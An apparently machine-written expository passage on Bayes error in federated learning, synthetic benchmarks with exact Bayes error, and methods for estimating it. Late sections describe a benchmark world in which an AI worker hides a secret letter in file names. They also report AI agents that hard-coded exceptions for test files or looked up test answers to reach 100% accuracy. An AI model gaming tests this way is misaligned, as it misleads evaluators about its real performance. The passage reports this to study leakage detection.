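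The distance term can matter more than the noise. Kuruzov, Vishovan and colleagues (2026), in *Asking the Crowd the Right Question*, assume that all clients observe one truth, each through its own systematic distortion, and that the distortions are independent and average out to zero. Each client then has a bias energy, which is the expected squared size of the distortion in its gradient. They derive the best client weight as proportional to

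1/(bias energy + noise variance/K)

where K is the number of examples per client. As K grows, the noise term disappears and the bias remains. They prove that a method which minimises the wrongly weighted objective exactly, with unlimited data, still has an excess loss on the order of the squared weighted bias.

In their example, one badly calibrated client has a bias energy of 100 and twenty others have a bias energy of 1. Averaging all 21 clients with equal weights gives an expected squared bias of 0.272, which is higher than four of the good clients would give on their own. The best weights reduce it to about 0.05.

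Kuruzov and colleagues also tested a federation in which the biased clients were not the noisy ones. Weighting by noise variance did worse there than equal weights. The two-client example reproduces this if client B's instrument reads 0.2 too high, because a server that measures only noise then gives client B too much weight. The expected squared error of the shared estimate is 0.029 with weights proportional to n/σ², 0.023 with weights by size and 0.019 with equal weights. The lowest possible error is 0.018, with 64% of the weight on the noisy client.

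### Noise that changes the right answer

Some label noise acts as a bias. Suppose that each input has one definite label and that half of the inputs are positive. Client B records all labels correctly, while client A records 60% of its positives as negative. If client A has weight α, then the pooled data record a positive input as positive with probability

0.4α + (1 − α) = 1 − 0.6α

This share falls below one half when α exceeds 5/6. With 90% of the weight on client A, only 46% of the records for such an input are positive, so the best shared classifier for the pooled records calls every input negative. Its error on the true labels is 50%, while client B alone could reach zero. More data from the same clients doesn't help, because most of the pooled records for these inputs have the wrong label.

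If some inputs are ambiguous, the shared classifier goes wrong at lower weights α. An input with true probability η has pooled probability η(1 − 0.6α). At α = 0.5, the classifier predicts positive only if η is above 0.71, so it errs on inputs with η between 0.5 and 0.71.

Here client A does make the shared model worse, and lowering its weight below 5/6 restores the correct rule on the inputs with definite labels. But its Bayes error is a poor guide to the damage, as other kinds of noise at client A show:

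| Noise in client A's labels | A's local Bayes error | Average entropy of A's labels | Shared rule is wrong on positives if A's weight exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all labels flipped | 0.20 | 0.50 | never |
| 45% of all labels flipped | 0.45 | 0.69 | never |
| 60% of positives recorded as negative | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 80% of positives recorded as negative | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| All positives recorded as negative | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

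The highest Bayes error in the table, 0.45, does not harm the shared rule. In the last row, client A's records are all negative, so its local Bayes error is zero, yet it does the most damage. A weight of 1/v would favour this client above all the others. Carey and Wu concede that their measure may fail when a client's data are very noisy or adversarial, but an office that never files a certain kind of report would produce the same pattern without ill intent.

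### Clients that disagree

Clients may also need different answers for the same input even when all their labels are correct. A single model that does not know which client an input came from then cannot be right for all of them. Its lowest possible error is the pooled Bayes error, which is at least the weighted average of the local Bayes errors.

The proof takes a few lines. Let π_k(x) be the share of client k among all the pooled inputs equal to x. These shares add up to one, and the pooled class probability is

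η(x) = Σ_k π_k(x) η_k(x)

The lowest error at x is min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). As a function of η, this is a tent with its peak at one half, so it is concave: its value at an average is at least the average of its values. Hence

min(η, 1 − η) ≥ Σ_k π_k min(η_k, 1 − η_k)

Averaging both sides over the pooled inputs gives

pooled Bayes error ≥ Σ_k α_k R*_k

Equality holds if the clients' Bayes classifiers agree, because the η_k(x) then all lie on the same side of the peak, and the tent is linear on each side. With more than two classes, the same argument works with the largest class probability, which is a convex function of the class probabilities.

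The newsletters in the junk-mail example illustrate the inequality. Suppose two offices get equally many newsletters, and recipients call them junk 30% of the time in one office and 60% in the other. The best separate filters would have error rates of 30% and 40%, or 35% on average. In the pooled data, newsletters are junk 45% of the time, so the best shared filter keeps them all and has an error rate of 45%. Telling the shared filter which office each message belongs to would bring the error back to 35%, since the extra 10 points come only from lacking that feature.

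At an input x, disagreeing with client k's Bayes classifier adds |2η_k(x) − 1| to that client's error. The shared model can give only one answer at x, and each possible answer adds a total error equal to the sum of π_k |2η_k(x) − 1| over the clients whose best answer it contradicts. The best shared model picks the answer with the smaller total, and that total is the gap at x. For the newsletters, the gap is 0.5 × |2 × 0.6 − 1| = 0.1.

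A client with uncertain labels therefore has little influence on the shared answer. Suppose client A has 90% of the weight and η_A = 0.45 at some input, while client B has 10% and η_B = 1. Predicting "positive" contradicts A and adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the error, while predicting "negative" contradicts B and adds 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The best shared answer is "positive", even though B has a ninth as much data as A. Clients with clear labels, and so a low local Bayes error, influence a shared model most.

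Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2020), in *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning*, describe an extreme case. Two clients have the same real-valued inputs and the same number of examples. Client 1 labels an input 1 if it is above zero, and client 2 labels it 1 if it is below zero. Neither client has any noise, so each has a local Bayes error of zero, which a simple threshold reaches. But in the pooled data every input is equally likely to have either label, so every shared classifier has an error of 0.5, no better than guessing.

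If client 1 instead had 90% of the examples, the best shared model would predict client 1's label for every input. Client 2 would then get a wrong answer for every input, but the pooled error would be only 10%, so an average over all examples can hide complete failure on one client.

### What separate models recover

Training a separate model for each client removes the gap between the pooled Bayes error and the average local Bayes error. In Mansour and colleagues' example, that gap is the entire error of 0.5. Separate models cannot reduce the local Bayes errors, which come from ambiguity within each client's own data.

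A client that trains alone, however, has only its own data. Mansour and colleagues bound its excess loss by a term of the order √(d/m₁), where m₁ is the number of the client's examples and d measures the size of the model family. For a shared model, the bound is of the order √(d/m) plus a discrepancy term, where m is the total number of examples. Joining can therefore reduce the square-root term by a factor of ten for a client with 1% of the data. They note that a keyboard app may have only hundreds of examples per user for a model family with d in the millions, so local training is often hopeless.

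The discrepancy is the largest difference, over all models in the family, between a model's loss on the client's data and its loss on the pooled data. This term is too pessimistic about noisy clients. Suppose clients A and B have equal weight, the same inputs and the same true rule, but 40% of A's labels are flipped. The true rule has an error of zero on B's data and 20% on the pooled data, so the discrepancy is at least 0.2, even though the best shared classifier is perfect on B's true labels. The bound increases with the difference in noise as if the clients had different true rules.

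To get some of the benefits of both options, Mansour and colleagues propose grouping similar clients, training on a mixture of local and pooled data, or averaging the predictions of a local and a shared model. They tested these methods on handwritten characters from 3,400 people. FedAvg's shared model averaged 84.3% accuracy on the people whose data it had trained on. Using two shared models, one for each of two groups of writers, gave 89.1%, and training the FedAvg model further on each person's own data gave 90.0%. Replacing one model with two gave most of this gain, which suggests that differences between writers had held the single model back. Noise alone could not explain the gain, because separate models do not lower a client's local Bayes error.

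Piana, Rini and Tomasin (2026), in *FedSwitch*, study a practical case of disagreement in which several radio base stations try to infer which region a transmitter is in, so that they can detect an impostor. Because the stations are in different places, the same received signal can indicate different regions at different stations. For two stations and two regions, they derive an upper bound on the probability that the FedAvg model misses an impostor at a fixed rate of false alarms. The bound grows with the total variation distance between the distributions of the signals that the two stations receive, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. If the distributions are the same and the decision thresholds agree, the bound equals the miss probability of the best possible test. The bound limits how far FedAvg can fall short of that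 test, but does not show that it does fall short.

The proposed remedy is to start with FedAvg and switch to local training once the shared model stops improving on the stations' own data. The stations in the simulations had only 112 training examples each, so they needed FedAvg first.

### Different noise, same rule

Noisy clients can cause difficulties even if they share the same Bayes classifier. For k such data sources with bounded noise, the method of Hanashiro and colleagues first trains a classifier on an even mixture of the sources. With enough data, the classifier's error on the mixture is at most ε above the average of the local Bayes errors, which here equals the pooled Bayes error.

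A classifier can have a low average excess error and still do badly on one source. With 20 sources and an average of 0.01, one source could have an excess error of 0.2 while the others have none. Excess error is never negative, so if the average is at most ε, at most half of the sources can have an excess error of 2ε or more. The method tests the classifier on each source, accepts it where it does well and trains again on the remaining sources.

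Most of the extra cost lies in these tests, and no method can avoid it. At a noise rate of 25%, the number of examples needed, up to constants and logarithms, is at least

d/ε + k × min(1/ε², d/ε)

where d again measures the size of the model family. For d = 1,000, k = 20 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 300,000 examples, compared with about 102,000 if the labels had no noise. Learning each source separately would take about 2,000,000. Joint training still saves a lot, but the noise triples its cost.

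If the learner must also match each source's unknown Bayes error, the lower bound gains a term k√d/ε, which is about 63,000 in the example. Without knowing the local Bayes error, one can't easily tell whether a client's high error comes from its noise or from a poor shared model. Carey and Wu's explanation has the same problem, since either could cause a high loss at a client.

### A gap that comes from the network

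Decentralised systems can also fall short because information takes time to travel. Carpentiero, Scala and colleagues (2026), in *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making*, consider a network of agents, such as sensors, that all try to answer the same question. There is no server, and each agent gets a new observation at each step and can exchange information only with its neighbours. Observations from distant agents arrive late, so at any time an agent lacks some of the latest ones that a central system would have.

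An agent can do no better than apply the Bayes classifier to the observations that could have reached it. Carpentiero and colleagues prove that the ratio of this classifier's error probability to that of the best central system tends to a constant, which is larger than one unless all informative agents are the agent's neighbours. They call this gap irreducible because no decentralised strategy can remove it.

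They work out the constant for a simple case. Each observation has a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of either 0 or ν, and the agents must decide which mean is correct. For agent k, the ratio tends to

exp((ν²/8) × Σ_j d_jk)

where d_jk is the number of steps by which the news from agent j lags behind. It is zero for neighbours.

With ten sensors in a line and ν = 1, the lags for an end sensor add up to 0 + 1 + … + 8 = 36, and the ratio is e^4.5, or about 90. For a middle sensor, they add up to 16, and the ratio is about 7. On average, the end sensor runs 3.6 steps behind the central system and the middle one 1.6 steps. The gap does not close over time, because the central system keeps collecting data too.

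All ten sensors are equally noisy here, so the effect does not come from a single noisy client. There is also no fixed error floor, since both error probabilities shrink towards zero as observations accumulate and only their ratio persists. The theorem does not apply directly to FedAvg, where a server combines updates to train a model rather than to answer one question from a stream of data.

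## Experiments on data whose Bayes error is known exactly

On real data the class probabilities are unknown, so nobody can say for certain how much of a model's error is excess error. Researchers therefore define a process that generates inputs and labels, and compute R* from it. They then draw a training set and a test set from the process, train models, and measure how far the test error lies above R*.

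### Two Gaussian classes

In the simplest case there are two equally common classes. The inputs of each class follow a normal distribution, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The scaled distance between the means is Δ = ‖Σ^(−1/2)(μ₁ − μ₂)‖, which counts how many standard deviations apart they are. The Bayes classifier puts its boundary halfway between them, and each class falls on the wrong side with the same probability. This gives

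R* = 1 − Φ(Δ/2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

If Δ = 1, then R* = 1 − Φ(0.5) = 30.9%. A model that puts the boundary half a standard deviation too close to the second mean misclassifies 15.9% of the first class and 50% of the second, for an overall error of 32.9%, about 2 points above R*. The formula does not depend on the number of input features, so adding useless ones does not change R*, though it makes the boundary harder to find. *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) reports that a neural network tested on this task, with means one unit apart, came very close to the Bayes error.

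With more than two classes there is no such formula. But if the classes share a covariance matrix, the regions where each class is most probable have flat boundaries, and Theisen and colleagues numerically compute the probability of a point falling in them. On a two-class problem with 784 features, their numerical answer agreed closely with the exact one.

### Images from an invertible model

Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, made datasets that look more like real images than Gaussian clouds do. They fitted a mixture of many Gaussians to each class of real face or digit images and drew new, slightly blurry images from the mixtures. They could compute the Bayes classifier for all 15 datasets they made this way, and its accuracy was always close to 100%.

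They studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to change a classifier's answer. They designed the data so that the Bayes classifier resisted such changes. The convolutional networks they trained were also highly accurate, but changes that people could barely see fooled them, even after training on a million images. So a network can have an error near R* without having learned the Bayes classifier's rule, because the error rate only counts disagreements with that rule on inputs that actually occur.

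Theisen and colleagues used generated images to measure how far models are from the Bayes error. Their generator is a normalising flow, a network that can be run in either direction without losing information. One direction turns an image into a point in a space where each class has a Gaussian distribution, with its own mean and a common covariance. The other turns random points from these Gaussians into images. After fitting a flow to a real dataset, they can generate as many new images as they like and compute the Bayes error R* from the Gaussians.

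An invertible change of features preserves the Bayes error, so the images have the same Bayes error as the Gaussians. The formal proof writes R* in terms of the ratios between the class densities at each point. Where the map stretches or squeezes space, it multiplies every class density by the same factor, which cancels in the ratios.

Theisen and colleagues get a family of datasets from one fitted flow by multiplying the covariance by τ², where τ is the *temperature*. They prove that R* never falls as τ rises. For two classes, the formula becomes 1 − Φ(Δ/(2τ)). With Δ = 4, the Bayes error is 0.003% at τ = 0.5, 2.3% at τ = 1 and 15.9% at τ = 2. For their synthetic MNIST digits, the Bayes error is 0.01% at τ = 1, 0.7% at τ = 1.4 and 29% at τ = 3.

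At each temperature they generated 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, as in the original datasets. They trained an ordinary convolutional network on the synthetic MNIST and a Wide-ResNet on a synthetic version of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. The Wide-ResNet was close to the best model then available for the real Fashion-MNIST.

Both networks came close to the Bayes error on the easier datasets, those with τ below 1 for MNIST and below 0.5 for Fashion-MNIST. The gap became significant above τ = 1.5 for MNIST and above τ = 1 for Fashion-MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST at τ = 1, Theisen and colleagues also tried a linear classifier, a network with one hidden layer, and the older image network AlexNet. The modern architecture did much better than these, but its error was still well above R*.

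Raising the temperature therefore increased both the Bayes error and the networks' excess error above it. If a client's noisy data behave the same way, some of that client's high error is excess error, which more data or better training could remove.

Networks can also end up well above a very low Bayes error. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) reports an experiment with flow-generated animal faces whose Bayes error is 0.23%. Five networks trained on 50,000 of these images had errors between 2.0% and 3.0%, roughly nine to thirteen times the limit. According to the paper, the gap closes with longer training, which suggests that much of it was optimisation error.

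### From constructed data to real benchmarks

Theisen and colleagues also ranked 11 real image datasets by the Bayes error, at τ = 1, of the flow they fitted to each. The table lists six of them, with the best published error rate they cite for each.

| Dataset | Bayes error of the fitted flow | Best published error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.46% | 0.30% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.36% | 3.09% |
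| CIFAR-100 | 4.59% | 3.92% |
| EMNIST, balanced (47 classes of handwritten characters) | 9.47% | 8.95% |
| EMNIST, by class (62 classes) | 16.4% | 24.0% |

The ranking assumes that each flow has learned the real distribution of its dataset, but often it hasn't. On six of the 11 datasets, a real model had a lower error than the Bayes error computed from the flow. Chance or tuning to the test set might explain differences of a fraction of a point, but not the difference on CIFAR-10. With a Bayes error of 2.46%, the best possible classifier would make about 246 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, but the cited model made about 30. The flow's version of CIFAR-10 must be much harder to classify than the real one.

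Theisen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no obvious way to check how close a flow's Bayes error is to the true one. On the datasets where the flows fitted best, though, ranking them by R* gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the best model's error. This gives the method some support, although all six datasets consist of handwritten characters.

Particle physicists have disagreed about the same assumption. Colliders produce jets, narrow sprays of particles, and physicists train classifiers to pick out the jets that come from top quarks. In *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, Geuskens, Gite and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to generate artificial jets whose probabilities they could compute exactly. When set to accept half of the top jets, the best possible rule lets through about one background jet in 3,300, while the best classifiers let through about one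 in 550. Going from one million to ten million training jets hardly helped, and the researchers concluded that today's classifiers are far from the limit.

In *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, Pang, Faroughy and colleagues (2025) fitted a flow-based model to the same jets and got nearly the opposite result, with the classifiers within a factor of two of the optimum. To find out which model was more accurate, they trained a transformer on jets generated by the flow model, for which they knew the true optimum. The transformer's probabilities made the two kinds of jet seem far easier to separate than they were. It had introduced differences between the classes that were not in its training data, perhaps by memorising particular jets, and the classifiers could not detect these differences.

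When classes are well separated, small mistakes in a fitted model can change its Bayes error substantially. In a toy example by Pang and colleagues, two Gaussian classes in ten dimensions have means of 0 and 1 in every coordinate, so the distance between the means is Δ = √10 and the Bayes error R* is 5.7%. If a fitted model puts the means at −0.1 and 1.1 instead, R* drops to 2.9%. The mistake is hard to detect within either class, because even the best test would rank a shifted point above an original one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

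Pang and colleagues concede that their flow model is also imperfect, so a real gap may remain. Koller and Reyes-González (2026), in *The fundamental limit of jet tagging*, have since applied the transformer method to jets from other particles and found much smaller gaps. They use the method to compare types of jet and don't treat the limits it computes as definitive. In all this work, the computed R* is exact for the generated data but only an estimate for the data that the generator imitates.

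### Text with exact probabilities

Researchers can also invent a task. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets the rules of three small worlds that a language model reads about in short memos. In the peer-review world, the question is whether a committee accepts a paper; in the credit-risk world, whether a company defaults within a year; and in the covert-transfer world, whether an AI worker hid a secret letter in a file name.

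Each case starts as a combination of factors, drawn with known probabilities. A fixed rule turns the factors into the label. A second rule decides which of them appear in the memo. Several combinations can produce the same memo but different labels, so the memo leaves the label uncertain, and the class probability is a ratio of two sums:

η(x) = P(combinations that give memo x and a positive label) / P(combinations that give memo x)

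The memos use one fixed phrase for each category and print the numerical measurements in fixed templates. A reader can therefore recover all the visible factors from the text, which contains no other information about the label, so η(x) is the same for the memo as for the factors. Memos also contain eight irrelevant details, such as the number of charts in a report.

Each world has three settings, which leave out more and more information:

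| World | Bayes error, Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 3.4% | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| Covert transfer | 1.9% | 7.4% | 14.5% |
| Credit risk | 2.6% | 10.8% | 16.7% |

In the credit-risk world, a company has a sector, a phase of the business cycle and eight financial factors with three levels each, which makes 78,732 combinations. It defaults when

cash generation + cash buffer + refinancing + shock < debt service + principal due

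The shock is a random adjustment that never appears in a memo. It is zero 76% of the time, +1 or −1 with probability 9% each, and +3 or −3 with probability 3% each. Memos at Low contain all eight factors, those at Medium omit the cash buffer, and those at High also omit the principal due.

One of the sample memos, at High, is about a healthcare company in a contraction. It has strong cash flow, little access to refinancing, moderate debt service, heavy dependence on three customers and plenty of room to adjust its operations. Under the rules its cash generation is 5.5 (7 for strong cash flow, minus 1.5 for the net effect of the contraction), its refinancing is 0 and its debt service is 2. It therefore defaults if the principal due exceeds the cash buffer plus the shock by more than 3.5. The chance of default depends on the two missing figures:

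| Principal due (probability) | Cash buffer 1 (45%) | Cash buffer 3 (27%) | Cash buffer 5 (28%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (48%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (27%) | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 (25%) | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Weighting the cells by their probabilities gives 12.3%, the figure Dai and colleagues attach to this memo. The best answer, "no default", is wrong for 12.3% of such companies.

If the memo also gave the principal due, the chance of default would rise to 47.7% in the worst case, where the principal is 6. That is still below one half, so the best answer would not change, and the lowest possible error for such companies would stay at 12.3%. A lender could use the principal to set better interest rates, but its yes-or-no answers would be wrong just as often. If the memo gave the cash buffer as well, the error would fall to 1.7%.

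Over the whole population, a bank that records neither figure has a Bayes error of 16.7%, against 2.6% for a bank that records both. Always predicting "no default" gives an error of 21.1%. Dai and colleagues can vary the randomness separately. Without any shock, the Bayes error at High is still 15.8%, and doubling the original chance of a shock raises it only to 17.6%. At Low, where the shock is the only source of error, doubling its chance doubles the Bayes error to 5.2%.

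They tested 16 models at Medium, giving each 25 example memos with outcomes. Eight were language models, and eight were decision models, which return a probability directly. They scored each model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities, which is the excess log loss. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two worlds. The decision models were mostly better value for money.

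More examples did not always help. In peer review, increasing the number of examples from 0 to 50 lowered the divergence of the decision model Jev from 0.248 to 0.203 but raised that of the language model GPT-5.6 Luna from 0.199 to 0.411.

Dai and colleagues also compared accuracies after 50 training examples, using logistic regression and an AI agent that wrote a prediction program. In peer review and credit risk, the largest gaps to the best possible accuracy were at Low, where the Bayes error is smallest. The opposite was true for the synthetic images of Theisen and colleagues. A likely reason is that a low temperature separates the image classes, making the boundary easy to find, whereas a memo at Low contains more factors, and 50 examples are few for learning how they combine. We therefore cannot tell from the size of the Bayes error how close a model will get to it.

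These numbers depend on rules and probabilities that Dai and colleagues made up, so we can't infer from them the Bayes error of lending decisions at an actual bank. A model that does well on their memos also may not do well on a bank's files.

### Checking estimators against the truth

Researchers can also use constructed tasks to test methods that estimate the Bayes error from data. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, object that researchers usually tested such methods only on synthetic data, which does not show how well they perform on realistic data. A method's failure on synthetic data is still informative.

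Dai and colleagues tried two estimators that compare each case with the cases most similar to it. With 4,000 cases from the peer-review and credit-risk worlds, the estimated range often lay entirely above the true Bayes error, especially at Low. The estimators use half of the cases as a reference, so in credit risk 2,000 cases must cover 78,732 combinations. A company's nearest neighbour will often differ from it in some factor that matters, and the estimator counts the resulting difference in outcome as noise. More data reduced the problem only slowly, and removing the irrelevant details did not eliminate it at Low. Someone using these estimators could easily conclude that a client with complicated but clean data was noisy.

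### Scores above the limit

As with the junk-mail filter, a model can score above the Bayes accuracy, 1 − R*, through luck in the test labels. Dai and colleagues therefore separate *realised accuracy*, the share of test labels the model predicted correctly, from *expected accuracy*, the average true probability of the answers it gave. Only realised accuracy can exceed the Bayes accuracy.

When the Bayes accuracy is 80%, the Bayes classifier's accuracy on 500 test items has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. It scores 82% or more about one time in seven, so chance can explain a score of 82%. A score of 90% is more than five standard deviations above the limit. Chance would almost never produce that, so the answers probably leaked or someone tuned the model to the test set.

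In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026), a network with hand-written weights classified all 120 test rows correctly on a task with a Bayes accuracy of 98.77%. This score is above the Bayes accuracy but harmless, because the Bayes classifier itself would get every row right with probability 0.9877^120, or about 23%.

Dai and colleagues built data whose Bayes error can be calculated exactly. In their covert-transfer world, a worker files reports under names that contain 16 random letters. In half of the cases it replaces one letter with a secret letter, at a position that depends on the type of report. At the Low setting the memo includes the secret letter, so the best rule is to look for it at the right position. This rule fails only when an unaltered name has the secret letter there by chance. Half of the names are unaltered and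 1 in 26 of those has the letter there, so the Bayes error is ½ × 1/26 = 1.9%. One agent worked out the positions from 50 examples and agreed with the Bayes classifier on all 500 test memos.

Another agent had access to the test answers and was told to maximise its accuracy on them. Its program used the correct rule but made exceptions for 11 test files, listed by name, whose matches were accidental. Its realised accuracy was 100%, but its expected accuracy was 96.2%, below the Bayes classifier's 98.2% on the same memos. A matching letter is a hidden one with probability 26/27, so each exception lowered the expected accuracy, and the agent could know it was correct only from the test answers.

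Removing the answer file did not expose this program, because the answers were already in its code. A credit-risk program, by contrast, looked up each memo in the file. It scored 100% with the file and 83.8% without it.

### Setting a ceiling on purpose

The Bayes accuracy of an ordinary benchmark is unknown, so a suspiciously high score is hard to recognise. *CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2026) solves this by changing the questions. Each question is given L equally acceptable answers, and only one, picked at random, is published. For example, a mathematics question may ask the solver to work out the answer and then either add or subtract 1. Even a model that solves every problem cannot know which version is in the answer key, so its best possible expected accuracy is 1/L, here 50%. A score significantly above this in a binomial test is a sign of leaked answers or tuning on the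 benchmark. The questions are real and only the random choice is artificial, so the ceiling does not depend on constructed data resembling real data.

They checked the alarm by leaking answers on purpose. Open models that continued their training on the published answers scored above the ceiling, and larger models did so after fewer passes. The alarm also worked when models never saw any answers. An automated search combined three language models using only their total scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models individually scored between 39.9% and 41.0%, and the combination scored 56.5%, above the 50% ceiling.

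The ceiling makes scores noisier. When Ishida and colleagues convert capped scores back into accuracy on the original questions, the standard deviation rises from about 1.1 points to 2.7 on GSM8K, and from 0.3 to 1.2 on MMLU, a larger multiple-choice test of knowledge.

A weak model can also benefit from many leaked answers without scoring above the ceiling, which would reveal the leak. For example, a model that can solve 40% of the original problems scores 20% when the ceiling is 50%, and would have to memorise 37.5% of the published answers just to reach the ceiling. Ishida and colleagues propose an additional check for such cases, but it requires a trusted evaluator with some access to the original answers.

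## Estimates of the Bayes error on real datasets

Real datasets usually have one label per input, which gives little information about the input's class probabilities. A scan labelled "tumour" may have had a 51% or a 100% chance of getting that label. To estimate R*, researchers either compare the labels of similar inputs and treat disagreement as uncertainty, or collect more information about each input, for instance by asking fifty people to label it.

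### Estimates from single labels

The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the label of the most similar training example. In 1967 Cover and Hart worked out how its error relates to R*. With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour is so close to the input that both have the same class probability η. The rule errs when their two labels differ, which has probability 2η(1 − η). Write r for the smaller of η and 1 − η, which is the Bayes error at that input. The rule's error there is 2r(1 − r). This is at least r, because r is at most one half. It is also a concave function of r, so its average over all inputs is at most its value at the average r. With two classes, therefore,

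R* ≤ R(1NN) ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

Solving the right-hand inequality for R* gives a lower bound:

R* ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2R(1NN)))/2

The rule's measured error rate thus bounds R* from both sides. If the rule errs on 20% of inputs, R* lies between 11.3% and 20%. In the junk-mail example, where the true R* is 21.5%, the rule would err on 27.4% of messages, which puts R* between 16.3% and 27.4%.

With limited data, an input's nearest neighbour may be quite different from it, and the rule then makes mistakes that noise didn't cause. Suppose a task has no noise, so its Bayes error is zero, but the rule errs on 20% of inputs because its examples are sparse. The formula still gives a lower bound of 11.3%. Dai and colleagues saw this kind of failure on their synthetic memos.

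Other estimators measure how much the two classes overlap. If the classes are equally common, R* = (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of inputs. This distance is hard to estimate directly when the inputs have many features, so statisticians often estimate a related measure, called a divergence, that gives upper and lower bounds on R*. Ushio and colleagues, reviewing these methods in 2025, note that estimates of bounds have relatively large biases. A method that estimates R* itself requires the user to know the smallest and largest values of the class densities, which is seldom realistic.

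Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025), in *BOLT*, replace the density estimates with a trained model. For any function h(x) with values between −1 and 0, they prove that

R* ≤ π₂ + π₂E₂[h(X)] − π₁E₁[h(X)]

where π₁ and π₂ are the shares of the two classes and E₁ and E₂ are averages over the inputs of each class. The right-hand side is the error rate of a classifier that answers "class 2" with probability −h(x). The bound is therefore the familiar fact that no classifier beats R*, derived from a divergence, and it is only as tight as the model behind h is good.

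The simplest upper estimate is the test error of the best available model. Several things can push it below R*:

- Researchers compare many models on the same test set, and the winner is partly lucky.
- Test inputs may also appear in the training data. Ishida and colleagues cite a count in which 3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 had duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set.
- The test labels may come from a different process than the one whose Bayes error is in question.

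Even a valid upper bound from the best model's error only shows that R* lies between zero and that error, so we can't tell from it whether the task is hard or the model is poor.

### Checking an estimator by adding noise

Checking that an estimate lies between zero and the best model's error is a weak test, because an estimator that always returns the same small number can pass it. Renggli and colleagues proposed a stricter test, FeeBee, which adds known amounts of label noise to the real dataset and checks whether the estimates rise as they should.

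With two classes, they replace each label with probability p by the result of a fair coin toss. The Bayes error of the altered dataset is then

R*_p = (1 − p)R* + p/2

If the best known model has error u, then R* is between 0 and u, and R*_p is between p/2 and p/2 + (1 − p)u. With u = 4%, the range is 0 to 4% without added noise, 25% to 27% at p = 0.5, and 45% to 45.4% at p = 0.9. An estimator that always returns 2% is within the range on the original data but 23 points below it at p = 0.5. The FeeBee score is how far the estimates fall outside the range, averaged over all noise levels, so lower is better.

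Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, point out that the range narrows as the noise grows, so at a high enough noise level the test should catch any constant error in an estimator. It misses an error that shrinks along with the range. Suppose R* is 1%, u is 4%, and an estimator returns p/2 + (1 − p) × 4% at every noise level p. It gets a perfect score, although its estimate for the original dataset is four times the true value. FeeBee also relies on u being a true upper bound, so taking u from a model that has overfitted the test set would distort the scores.

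### Averaging soft labels

Ishida and colleagues estimate R* without a model and without the inputs. Suppose each of n inputs has a soft label c_i, the probability that its label is positive. The estimate is

(1/n) Σ_i min(c_i, 1 − c_i)

This is the formula for R* with an average over the sample in place of the average over the population. Each term lies between 0 and 1/2, so a standard inequality for averages of bounded quantities applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within

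√(log(2/δ)/(8n))

of the true R*. For 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, that is 0.7 percentage points. The number of features does not appear in the bound, so images are no harder than spreadsheets. A hospital could publish its doctors' stated confidence in each diagnosis, with no patient records, and anyone could compute the estimate.

They tested the method on pairs of Gaussian classes in 2, 10 and 20 dimensions. It came close to the true value with few samples, while a neural network needed many more examples before its test error approached R*. They also put the network's own probabilities into the formula. In most of the set-ups this gave too low a value, because networks tend to be overconfident. (The entropy of a client's model, which Carey and Wu use to measure a client's noise, has the same weakness.)

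The method even works when only the positive cases have soft labels, provided that someone knows the share π₊ of positives in the population. The Bayes error is then

R* = π₊ (1 − E₊[max(0, 2 − 1/η(X))])

where E₊ is the average over positive cases. In the junk-mail example, 66.5% of all mail is junk, and circulars make up 71.4% of the junk. For circulars the term inside the average is 2 − 1/0.95 = 0.947, and for newsletters and invitations it is zero. The formula gives 0.665 × (1 − 0.714 × 0.947) = 0.215, the correct answer, without any data on wanted mail.

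### Too few annotators

True soft labels are rarely available. The usual substitute is the share of annotators who chose each label, but with few annotators this makes the estimate of R* too low. For example, if three people label an input with η = 0.5, they all agree with probability 1/4, and the input contributes 0 to the estimate. Otherwise they split two to one, and it contributes 1/3. The average contribution is 0.25, half the correct value of 0.5. The table gives the average contribution for other cases.

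| Annotators per input | η = 0.5 (correct value 0.5) | η = 0.3 (correct value 0.3) | η = 0.1 (correct value 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.098 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.100 |

For the whole junk-mail example, three annotators per message would give an average estimate of 13.7% instead of 21.5%. Labelling more messages would not reduce this bias, because it comes from the number of annotators per message. The bias is always downwards because min(c, 1 − c) is concave.

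Ishida and colleagues proved that the bias disappears as the number m of annotators grows, but their bound is very loose. For 10,000 inputs with 50 annotators each, it allows a bias of 0.557, which is more than the largest possible Bayes error. Ushio and colleagues proved a much tighter one. At an input with class probability η, the bias is at most the smaller of

η(1 − η)/(m|2η − 1|) and √(π/(2m))

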